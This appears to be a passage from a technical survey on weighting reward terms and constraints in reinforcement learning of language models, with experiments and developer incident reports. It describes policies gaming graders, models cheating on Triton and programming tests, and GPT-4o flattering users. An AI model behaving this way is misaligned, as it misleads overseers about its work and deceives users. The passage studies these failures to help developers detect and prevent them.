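Policies can also learn to address the grader directly. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, the model could earn an easy reward by writing a few trivial criteria for itself, so the format reward is highest for ten criteria and zero for five or fewer. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when a required derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers had full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the criterion weights had no effect in those groups. The remedy was to make the grader quote supporting text for each mark and then apply the original weights to the corrected marks.

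*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known biases to the grader to study when exploitation begins. In ordinary training, where the biases are unknown, developers can compare two graders. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) re-grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with a stronger model from another family and tracks the share of criteria that the training grader passes but the stronger model rejects. Every criterion counts equally in this share, so errors on one heavily weighted criterion could double and hardly change it. Developers should track such a criterion separately.

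## Experiments that trade mean reward for fewer failures of one kind

Suppose 0.5% of a model's outputs have a serious fault, and the composite reward subtracts 2 for each one. Eliminating the fault would raise the mean reward by only 0.01. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean over 1,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.016, and two runs with identical weights may differ by more than that. As the first section explained, the failures need to be counted separately.

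Counting failures also takes many outputs. Five failures in 1,000 outputs give an estimate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. Finding no failures in 1,000 outputs only rules out rates above about 0.3%. A developer needs roughly 9,400 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. These figures assume independent outputs. If several outputs come from the same prompt, the developer should compute the interval by resampling whole prompts.

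### Four ways to target a failure

Let $z(x,y)$ be 1 if an output has the fault and 0 if not, and let $r$ be the rest of the composite reward. The simplest method subtracts a penalty, $R = r - \lambda z$. At $\lambda = 2$, one percentage point fewer failures always offsets a drop of 0.02 in the mean of $r$. *InvThink* (2025), on training models to reason about possible harms before answering, describes a small penalty of this kind. The reward is 1 minus a risk score, minus another 0.3 if the model refuses a prompt that a judge considers safe. Refusing such a prompt with zero risk gets a reward of 0.7, so answering gets a higher reward if the answer's risk score is below 0.3.

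Under group normalization, a very large penalty can leave the update almost unaffected by differences in quality among the outputs without the fault. If one output in a group of 16 has the fault, its advantage approaches −3.9 as the penalty grows, and the advantages of the other 15 all approach +0.26.

A second method extends the gates and grouped rubric criteria described earlier to the whole reward, and pays it only if the output meets every condition:

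$$R = r \prod_j c_j$$

Each $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets condition $j$ and 0 otherwise. The formula works only if rewards are never negative. If an output had a raw preference score of −1.5, failing a condition would raise its reward to 0.

Conjunctive rewards are also rarely earned when the conditions are hard. If an output meets each of three conditions 20% of the time, independently, only 0.8% of outputs earn a reward, and about 94% of groups of eight contain no rewarded output. Fan, Li and colleagues (*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, 2026) had this problem when training models to solve mathematics problems in the language of the question. Their reward is 1 only if the language, format and answer are all correct. Because such outputs were scarce in some languages, they added parts of worked solutions to the training prompts and gradually withdrew them.

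| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Reward for format and correctness | 3.3% |
| With an added language reward | 26.3% |
| Conjunctive reward with hints | 28.6% |

Without a reward for language, the model drifted almost entirely into English. Adding this reward produced most of the gain. The last row combines the conjunctive reward with the hints, so it gives little evidence for the conjunctive reward alone.

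A third method sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the failure rate and maximizes reward within it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[z] \le \varepsilon$$

The fourth replaces the mean reward with the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outputs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_c \Big(c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,c-R)\big]\Big)$$

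The best $c$ is the reward that a share $\alpha$ of outputs fall below. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1%, sound outputs earn 1, faulty ones earn −1, and 0.5% are faulty. Half of the worst 1% are then faulty, so their average reward is 0. Eliminating the fault raises that average to 1, a change 100 times as large as the change in the overall mean. But the estimate is noisy, because only about five outputs in a batch of 512 contribute to it. CVaR also acts on whatever scores lowest, which may be honest failures on hard prompts. For a yes-or-no fault rarer than $\alpha$, optimizing CVaR on the fault marker alone is the same as using a penalty of $1/\alpha$, because the average over the worst share is the failure rate divided by $\alpha$.

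### Turning a limit into a weight

To handle the limit, introduce a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and define the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \varepsilon\big)$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ makes $L$ as low as one likes. If it stays within the limit, the lowest value of $L$ is the ordinary objective, at $\lambda = 0$. So the policy with the highest minimum over $\lambda$ solves the constrained problem. Rearranging gives

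$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda z] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\varepsilon$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so for any fixed $\lambda$, maximizing $L$ means maximizing the penalized reward $r - \lambda z$, with the multiplier $\lambda$ as the penalty's weight. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard duality result to show that the right multiplier exists whenever some policy stays strictly within the limit. An ideal run with that weight fixed from the start would reach the same policy as an ideal run with the limit.

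Training usually finds the multiplier by adjusting it after each policy update. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}_\pi[z]$, and stepping against it gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat z - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\hat z$ is the failure rate measured on recent outputs and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the failure rate exceeds the limit and shrinks once it falls below.

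This rule responds slowly to rare faults. At $\eta = 0.5$, a failure rate of 20% against a limit of 10% adds 0.05 to the multiplier per update, so the multiplier rises by 1 after 20 updates. A rate of 1% against a limit of 0.5% adds only 0.0025, so the same rise takes 400 updates. At a true rate of 0.5%, a batch of 32 outputs contains no failures about 85% of the time. For a rare fault, developers need a larger step size and a failure rate averaged over many batches.

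### Estimating the multiplier from stored outputs

Because the optimal policy for each $\lambda$ is an exponential tilt of the reference model, developers can estimate the multiplier before training. Substituting the tilted policy into $L$ leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(r-\lambda z)/\beta}\Big] + \lambda\varepsilon$$

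The function is convex, and its derivative is $\varepsilon$ minus the failure rate of the tilted policy. Its minimum is therefore at the $\lambda$ where the predicted failure rate equals the limit $\varepsilon$, or at zero if the policy meets the limit without a penalty. The formula uses only scores of the reference model's outputs, and a laptop can find the minimum by bisection.

If every prompt has the same failure rate $p_0$ before the penalty, the answer is

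$$\lambda^* = \beta \log \frac{p_0/(1-p_0)}{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Reducing failures from 2% to 0.5% at $\beta = 0.1$ requires a multiplier of about 0.14. If the same 2% comes entirely from 4% of the prompts, each failing half the time, the multiplier has to be about 0.19, because the penalty must change the policy much more on those prompts. In the earlier four-output example, a limit of 6% corresponds to a rule weight of about 3.

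Huang and colleagues tested this approach on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They stored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with published models of helpfulness and safety. Their constraint required the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. For eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4, they calculated the multiplier and trained a model on preferences generated from the weighted score. The measured safety gains closely followed the predicted ones, and the trained models nearly met the constraints. Larger multipliers raised safety scores and lowered helpfulness scores, and separate judgments by GPT-4 Turbo showed the same trade-off.

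This is this section's most direct evidence that stored outputs can predict the effect of a weight on a trained model, but it has limits. The same safety model supplied both the prediction and the measurement, so a fault it misses would not appear in either. The training used ranked pairs of responses, which gives less room for new behaviour than reinforcement learning with fresh outputs. An average safety score can also improve while a rare, severe failure stays as common as before.

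The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimated multiplier stabilized with around 600 prompts for reasonably large margins, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins, probably because of the small-sample bias described in the theory section. Storing 16 outputs per prompt is enough for checking rankings, but would probably lead to an overestimate of the multiplier for a strict limit.

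### Constrained training

Two papers from 2023 brought this method to language models. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Its objective, as restated in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to maximize helpfulness while keeping the expected harm score below a threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds on the separate terms of a composite reward and adjusted the weights during training to keep the policy from over-optimizing any one term. Huang and colleagues object that alternating between policy and multiplier updates takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. In their comparison, their models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than models from the other methods tested, including the published Safe RLHF model.

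*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compared a conjunctive reward, weighted sums and limits on failures when training a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, a task where failures are easy to define. The conjunctive reward is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. The runs with limits maximize progress and comfort, with a limit of 1% on each of the first three failures.

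| Training | Collisions | Leaves drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7% | 21.1% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Conjunctive reward | 10.3% | 20.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Equal weights | 9.2% | 33.9% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Tuned weights | 6.8% | 23.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Limits | 4.3% | 7.2% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The methods in the last three rows normalize each term separately. Limits cut departures from the drivable area by two thirds, but the car made less progress. The other methods increased progress, but all of them caused more collisions than the starting model. Girgis and colleagues blame the lack of signal from the conjunctive reward when a plan breaks any rule. That may be only part of the explanation. If the four faults were independent, the starting model's pass rates would imply that about 73% of its plans avoid all of them. When every plan in a group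 passes, their rewards differ only in progress and comfort, so normalization may have taught the model to drive faster in general.

The comparison favours limits as a way to find good weights, but other fixed weights might do as well. The team tried only two sets, and the tuned set gave a weight of 0.8 to staying in the drivable area. The limits also did not hold outside training. On these deliberately difficult test scenes, both faults in the table stayed well above 1%. On a second set of synthetic scenes, collisions rose to 14.7% and departures from the drivable area to 17.0%.

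The team also trained models to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and limiting wrong answers and two kinds of format error. With 7 billion parameters, the constrained model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average, while GDPO with fixed weights answered 76.8% correctly in 127 tokens. The limit on wrong answers kept the model from sacrificing correctness for shorter answers, much as GDPO's conditional length reward does. At 1.5 billion parameters, the constrained model was 8 points more accurate at nearly the same length.

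#### Limits on harmful answers and refusals

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) limits two opposing failures at once in a 2-billion-parameter model that answers requests combining text and images. Some of these requests put the harmful part in the image. The limits allow harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals on at most 10% of harmless ones. Without the second limit, a policy could satisfy the first by refusing everything. As in Mu and colleagues' study of hand-set weights, stronger pressure against unsafe answers can also lead the model to refuse harmless requests.

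A small open model scored the outputs during training, and a different model judged them afterwards. Each figure below is the average of three training runs of 80 steps.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

With corrected scores, harmful answers fell in all three runs. The refusal column covers only 100 harmless prompts, so the rise is from about one refusal to four. On a larger set of 400, refusals stayed at 1% to 2%. Instead of mean reward, Han reports accuracy on a general benchmark, which barely changed. By comparison, instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5.0% but made it refuse 25% of the 100 harmless prompts.

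The constrained model met the 10% limit on harmful answers on one set of requests but not on another. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in optimized images, it gave harmful answers to 12.8% of requests, compared with 28.9% after training without limits.

### How a limit can fail to take effect

Han's table includes corrected scores because the raw scorer overstated refusals. When the model refused 2% of harmless requests, the scorer gave a rate of 18%. The refusal multiplier responds to the measured rate, so it kept rising although the model was well within the limit. The growing penalty on refusals then made the limit on harm harder to meet. Han labelled a few hundred training outputs and used them to convert scores into accurate rates. After the correction, the refusal multiplier fell to zero.

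If the scorer overstates the failure rate by $b$ and the multiplier settles between zero and its maximum, the true rate settles at $\varepsilon - b$. If $b$ exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$, no policy can meet it and the multiplier climbs to its cap. Han confirmed this by distorting another scorer's scores without changing their order. Inflated scores drove both multipliers to the cap of 10 in every run. Deflated scores switched the limits off, and harmful answers ended at 12.2%, against 7.5% with the original scores. Training can therefore enforce the wrong limit even when the scorer ranks outputs perfectly. Limits on rare faults require even more accuracy, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs cannot be used to enforce a limit of 0.5%.

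Group normalization causes a different failure. On a harmful request, Han's basic reward is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the scorer's probability that the answer is harmful. The penalty changes this to $1 - (1+\lambda)p$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ has no effect. In Han's runs, $\lambda$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and the rate of harmful answers ended at 10.2%, no better than in runs without limits.

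If the penalty and the reward measure different things, raising the multiplier has an effect, but it also changes the influence of every other term. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalizing each term before combining them, as GDPO does. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics runs, this change alone raised correctness from 73.1% to 88.7%. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, also normalizes reward and safety cost separately. The drawback is that the multiplier's meaning then depends on how many outputs in the group are faulty. A single faulty output in a group of 16 loses about 3.9 times the multiplier, but if half the group is faulty, each faulty output loses exactly the multiplier. Han also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which keeps the multiplier's original meaning. Harmful answers then fell from 13.1% without limits to 6.1% with them, and the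 policy stayed closer to the reference model.

### Failures that escape the detector

A penalty applies only to the failures that the detector finds. Suppose the reference model produces 3% detectable faults and 1% undetectable ones, and either kind earns 0.3 more than a sound output. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy without a penalty would be faulty 46% of the time. A very large penalty eliminates the detectable faults, but the undetectable ones rise from 1% in the reference model to 17%. That is still much less than 46%, but the measured failure rate is zero, so anyone relying on the detector would think the problem solved. If faulty outputs earned no extra reward, the undetectable ones would stay at about 1%, so the danger is greatest for faults that earn more reward than sound outputs.

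Cheating on programming tasks is one such fault. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors in the Triton language. A program can cheat by passing the tests while leaving the real computation to an existing library. The correctness reward is a product of checks: the program must contain Triton code, do the essential computation itself and give correct results. A language model helps with the second check.

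They also tested AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training rewarded correct results and used simple rules to check syntax. The table shows the share of 100 tasks for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | Single operations, no cheating check | Single operations, with check | Combined operations, no cheating check | Combined operations, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
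| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

On combined operations, nearly all of AutoTriton's apparent success came from invalid programs. The model it started from wrote at least one valid program for 49% of these tasks, but AutoTriton did so for only 11%. Training evidently made the undetected shortcut more common. Imitation learning may have contributed, because it was also part of AutoTriton's training.

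The stricter reward explains only part of TritonRL's better result. After imitation learning, TritonRL already wrote valid programs for 55% of combined tasks, and reinforcement learning raised this to 63%. The reinforcement learning trained it only on single operations, and many of its solutions to combined operations still relied on the shortcut. Woo and colleagues used the same checks for the reward and the evaluation, so a program that the language model wrongly accepted would have counted as a success in both.

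Developers can look for this problem by having people inspect a sample of outputs that passed the detector. If 300 such outputs contain no faults, the true fault rate among outputs that pass is probably below 1%. Han asked a person to label 200 responses without seeing the automatic judgements. Projecting those labels onto one pair of runs gives harmful-answer rates of 13.6% with raw scores and 8.2% with corrected ones, close to the automatic judge's 12.7% and 7.1%. With a stricter judge that could see the images, the rate fell from 20.8% to 12.6%. So most of the improvement was real, but the absolute rate depends heavily on the judge, and no result from one judge can establish that a model meets a 10% limit.

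### A fixed exchange rate or a limit

A fixed penalty makes sense when each failure does about the same harm and the developer can estimate that harm. If a missing heading wastes ten seconds of a reader's time, the hundredth missing heading does no more harm than the first. The policy should then accept more of them when avoiding them would lower quality a lot, and fewer when avoiding them is easy. A limit doesn't push the failure rate below the limit, even when avoiding failures is easy. In a small navigation task, Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 1% on dangerous moves, and with separately normalized terms the failure rate rose towards the limit. In one of Han's runs with a loose limit of 20%, the multiplier returned to zero, and harmful answers ended at 12.0%, compared with 12.2% with no limit.

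The case for a limit is strongest when a contract, a regulation or the capacity of a review team sets the acceptable rate. The developer then knows that rate in advance, while the weight that achieves it depends on the scorer, the prompts and $\beta$. *SafeDojo* similarly objects that results under a fixed penalty are sensitive to a hand-chosen weight. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that avoiding incitement or unlawful requests is a constraint on language and not just another quality to maximize. That argument supports a ban more than a limit on the average rate, which allows some such outputs. An average can also hide concentrated failures. An overall rate of 0.5% may mean a rate of 10% on one prompt in twenty and no failures on the rest. Developers who care about that need separate limits for different kinds of prompts.

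A developer can use each approach to check the other. At the optimum, the multiplier is how much the objective would rise per unit increase in the allowed failure rate. If it settles at 2, allowing one more percentage point of failures would raise the objective by about 0.02. A developer who thinks 2 is an absurdly high or low weight for failures should reconsider the limit. The multiplier can also have a minimum above zero, so that some penalty remains after the policy meets the limit.

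A fixed penalty would be easier to justify if one weight produced similar failure rates across scorers, models and prompt sets, because that would remove the main reason for adjusting the weight during training. Han's results are weak evidence against this. With one scorer, a fixed harm weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers, close to the 7.6% under a 10% limit. With the other scorer, the same weight gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% under a corrected limit. Each figure comes from a single run. Three runs under the 10% limit with the first scorer ended at 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

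A better test would train several models at each fixed weight and at each limit, using several values of both, then plot mean reward against a failure rate measured by an independent judge. In theory, fixed weights and limits should produce the same curve. If they do, the better method is the one whose failure rate varies less between runs. Han's three runs without limits ended with failure rates between 10.0% and 12.2%, a narrower range than the three with a limit.

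## What developers have reported from deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI added a new term to the reward for GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. A year later, the company traced frequent mentions of goblins in model outputs to another reward term. OpenAI's accounts of the two cases are the most detailed public descriptions of how one reward term can cause a fault in a widely used product, but they omit the weights.

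### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them in one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of the data, among others. One change was a reward term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers.

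The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see there was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

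OpenAI published no weights and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that votes sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the combined effect of the changes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the earlier statement "relatively thin".

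Adding a term can weaken an old one even if the old term's weight stays the same. In an invented example, the primary reward scores honest answers 0.20 higher than sycophantic ones, and each of two changes shifts this gap by 0.12 in favour of sycophancy. Honest answers still lead by 0.08 with either change alone, but sycophantic answers lead by 0.04 with both. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, which fits this pattern. The same result would also be possible if the votes alone caused the fault, because none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

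#### Tests that missed the fault

The automated tests of the new model generally gave good results, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the model before its release. The company judges such A/B tests by votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Votes were also part of the new reward, so a model that earned more votes by flattery would have looked like an improvement. The section on re-scoring describes the same problem with taking a failure label from the reward.

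Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers, broader automated tests and a list of known limitations with each update. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give long-term user satisfaction a heavy weight, but it did not explain in either statement how it would measure this.

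#### What stored answers could have shown

Before training, OpenAI could have scored pairs of answers in which one agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, as Shapira and colleagues did with public reward models. Comparing the old and new rewards on these pairs would have shown on how many prompts the agreeing answer began to outscore the correcting one, and at what weight on user votes. This would have required a way to predict votes on answers that no user had seen. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned votes into a reward.

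The comparison would have covered only part of the update, because testing the changes to memory or the fresher data requires new outputs. Memory changes what the model reads before it answers, and fresher data changes what it learned earlier. Short stored exchanges also wouldn't have shown whether the model validates a user's anger over a long conversation. To find the problem, someone would still have needed to suspect sycophancy or read the answers that moved up in the ranking.

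### Goblins and the "Nerdy" reward

The second fault was mostly harmless, but OpenAI has better evidence that a reward contributed to it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company found the increase in November 2025 while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, but it did not look alarming at the time.

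GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures more often, and a second investigation led to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt specified a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure is the share of datasets, not the share of sentences or answers that mention a goblin, or the share of pairs in which the goblin answer scored higher.

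OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. With several hundred datasets, it would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The audit also does not separate the effect of creature words from the effect of general playfulness. OpenAI designed the reward to favour playful answers, and an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways. Replacing the goblin with an ordinary comparison and scoring the answer again would show how much of the extra reward came from the word itself.

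#### Spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without those instructions. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompts.

A rewarded habit can also spread through later training. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for a model to imitate, so the habit can become more common with each round. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual.

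In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in small open models. They trained the models to imitate answers that mention goblins, using the default prompt, a persona prompt (an instruction to play a certain character), or one and then the other.

| Training | Goblin mentions under the persona prompt | Goblin mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
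| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone had almost no effect on goblin mentions under other prompts. In a model that already mentioned goblins often under its default prompt, the same training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. OpenAI's models may have been more like this second model, since goblin mentions were already spreading before GPT-5.4. But the experiment used imitation learning, which gives a model explicit examples of the habit, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

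Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that applies only under the default prompt. They trained one model to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt. With the penalty, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model could cheat on programming tasks by writing its own test function. It cheated on 42% to 55% of tasks without a penalty and on at most 0.2% with the default-prompt penalty, and it kept most of its gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty with the same coefficient also stopped the cheating, but the model learned little, so the choice of prompts for a penalty can matter as much as its size.

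#### The remedy and an earlier audit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning them. Removing a term from the reward does not undo what a model learned from it, or remove the resulting examples from later training data.

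OpenAI could have run the same audit before training, without knowing to look for goblins. For each reward term, a developer can list the words that are more common in the higher-scoring outputs to a prompt than in the lower-scoring ones. Detecting rare words this way requires a large store of outputs. Repeating the audit on outputs from partway through training would make a growing habit easier to detect.

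Even a perfect audit of the Nerdy reward would not have predicted the spread, because the reward did not apply to ordinary prompts and changing its weight would not have changed any ranking there. Detecting the spread requires a short training run and then counting the same words in responses to prompts outside the reward's scope.

### Reward recipes in technical reports

Technical reports on released models usually list the reward terms, but few give the weights. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives more detail than most. During training on human preferences, the model wrote 16 outputs per prompt, and a grader model compared them in pairs and scored each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The outputs quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer, although the grader judged only the answer.

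NVIDIA responded with two length terms, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, each with a weight of 0.5. If $\ell_i$ is the length of output $i$, its score on a length term is

$$1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

minus the group's average of the same quantity. The shortest of the 16 outputs therefore earns 0.5 more than the longest on each term, whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. Unlike the fixed token limit in the mathematics sweep, this relative score continues to reward shorter outputs for as long as their lengths differ at all.

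An output also gets a bonus of 0.5 for having the shortest reasoning in its group and another 0.5 for having the shortest answer, but only if its helpfulness score is in roughly the top fifth of the group. An output that is shortest on both can gain up to 2 points over one that is longest on both, a large amount on a scale from 1 to 5. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. It gives no results for other coefficients, so the 30% is the effect of the whole recipe and does not show whether 0.25 would have been enough.

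NVIDIA also gives the weights it used to train the grader. A format error subtracts 10 points, and each unit of error in the two helpfulness scores or the ranking of the pair subtracts 1 point. Those prediction errors can subtract at most 13 points in total, so the format penalty is larger than the penalty for all but the worst predictions.

#### Separate rewards and weighted teachers

DeepSeek's more recent approach avoids putting every goal into one reward. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the company first trains separate specialist models, each with rewards for its own field. It applies different length penalties to specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. For tasks without a checkable answer, a model that grades with rubrics replaces the usual learned reward model. DeepSeek then trains one final model to match more than ten specialists by minimizing

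$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$. If all the specialists apply to the same prompt, the policy that minimizes this sum satisfies

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \prod_i \pi_{E_i}(y|x)^{\,w_i/\sum_j w_j}$$

Each specialist's log-probability then has the same role as a reward term in the exponential tilt, with $w_i$ as its weight. In practice the final model learns mathematics mainly from the mathematics specialist and programming from the programming specialist, so the weights may largely determine how much each field counts. DeepSeek writes that the weights typically reflect each specialist's importance, but its description includes no values for them or for the length penalties, and no comparison of different choices.

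*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, also separates tasks with checkable answers from tasks without them. For research reports, a grader marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the team converted the three marks into two reward values and reports that training then converged faster. Like a weight, this conversion determines how much reward partial success earns, but the paper's description gives no coefficient.

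When each type of prompt has its own reward, the mix of prompts partly determines how much each reward influences training, as the weights would. NVIDIA keeps each field's share of every batch fixed. It trains on all fields at once because training on a single environment often caused lasting damage to results in others. DeepSeek instead replaced its mixed stage of reinforcement learning with specialist models, and says this avoids a loss of performance common in mixed training. The two companies used different models and data, so their reports do not settle which approach is better.

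#### A bonus for meeting every criterion

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, publish a complete formula for two of their rewards. They work at Surge AI, a company that builds training data, and trained several research versions of an NVIDIA model on its datasets. If $c$ is the share of rubric criteria that an output meets, and $a$ is 1 when it meets all of them and 0 otherwise, the reward is

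$$\frac{c + w\,a}{1 + w}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

With ten criteria, going from eight met to nine adds 0.07 to the reward, and going from nine to ten adds 0.40 because the output then earns the bonus for meeting every criterion. Mehta and Chen note that most of the spread in reward within a group comes from this bonus. Their reward is a milder form of the conjunctive reward, since an output that misses one criterion still earns 0.6. After training, the share of outputs meeting every criterion rose from 27.3% to 35.5% on their own benchmark of complex instructions. That gain is relative to the untrained model, so it does not show how much the bonus contributed.

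In two of their other results, an average and a failure rate diverge. They tested two versions of the model on the same business tasks, one trained on questions about documents and the other trained to use office software. In the office software training, the reward fell to zero or below if the model changed something it was supposed to leave alone.

| Training | Gain in tasks passed, points | Tasks with a broken rule, before | Tasks with a broken rule, after |
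|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 8.0 | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Office software | 12.7 | 37.3% | 32.5% |

Both versions passed more tasks, but the first also broke rules more often. The penalty is a likely reason for the difference, but the second version was also trained on tasks much closer to the test. Retraining it without the penalty would test whether the penalty was responsible.

### Limits of incident reports as evidence

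The GPT-4o update changed at least three things at once. To isolate the effect of the vote reward, OpenAI would have to train a model with every other change but without that reward, and train both versions more than once to measure the variation between runs. Neither account includes such a comparison. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions.

The evidence against the Nerdy reward is stronger, because OpenAI measured the reward's preference directly and tracked the habit during training. The results of the remedy add little to that evidence. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that step removed the Nerdy prompt from users' conversations without changing the trained model. For later models, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so a further fall would not show how much each change contributed.

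Wang and colleagues isolated one such cause by building a fixed preference for certain wording into a grader and training models with and without it. On both datasets, the score without the bias eventually levelled off or fell while the biased reward kept rising. The experiment shows that a preference for particular words is enough to cause reward hacking, but it can't show how large a part such a preference played at OpenAI.

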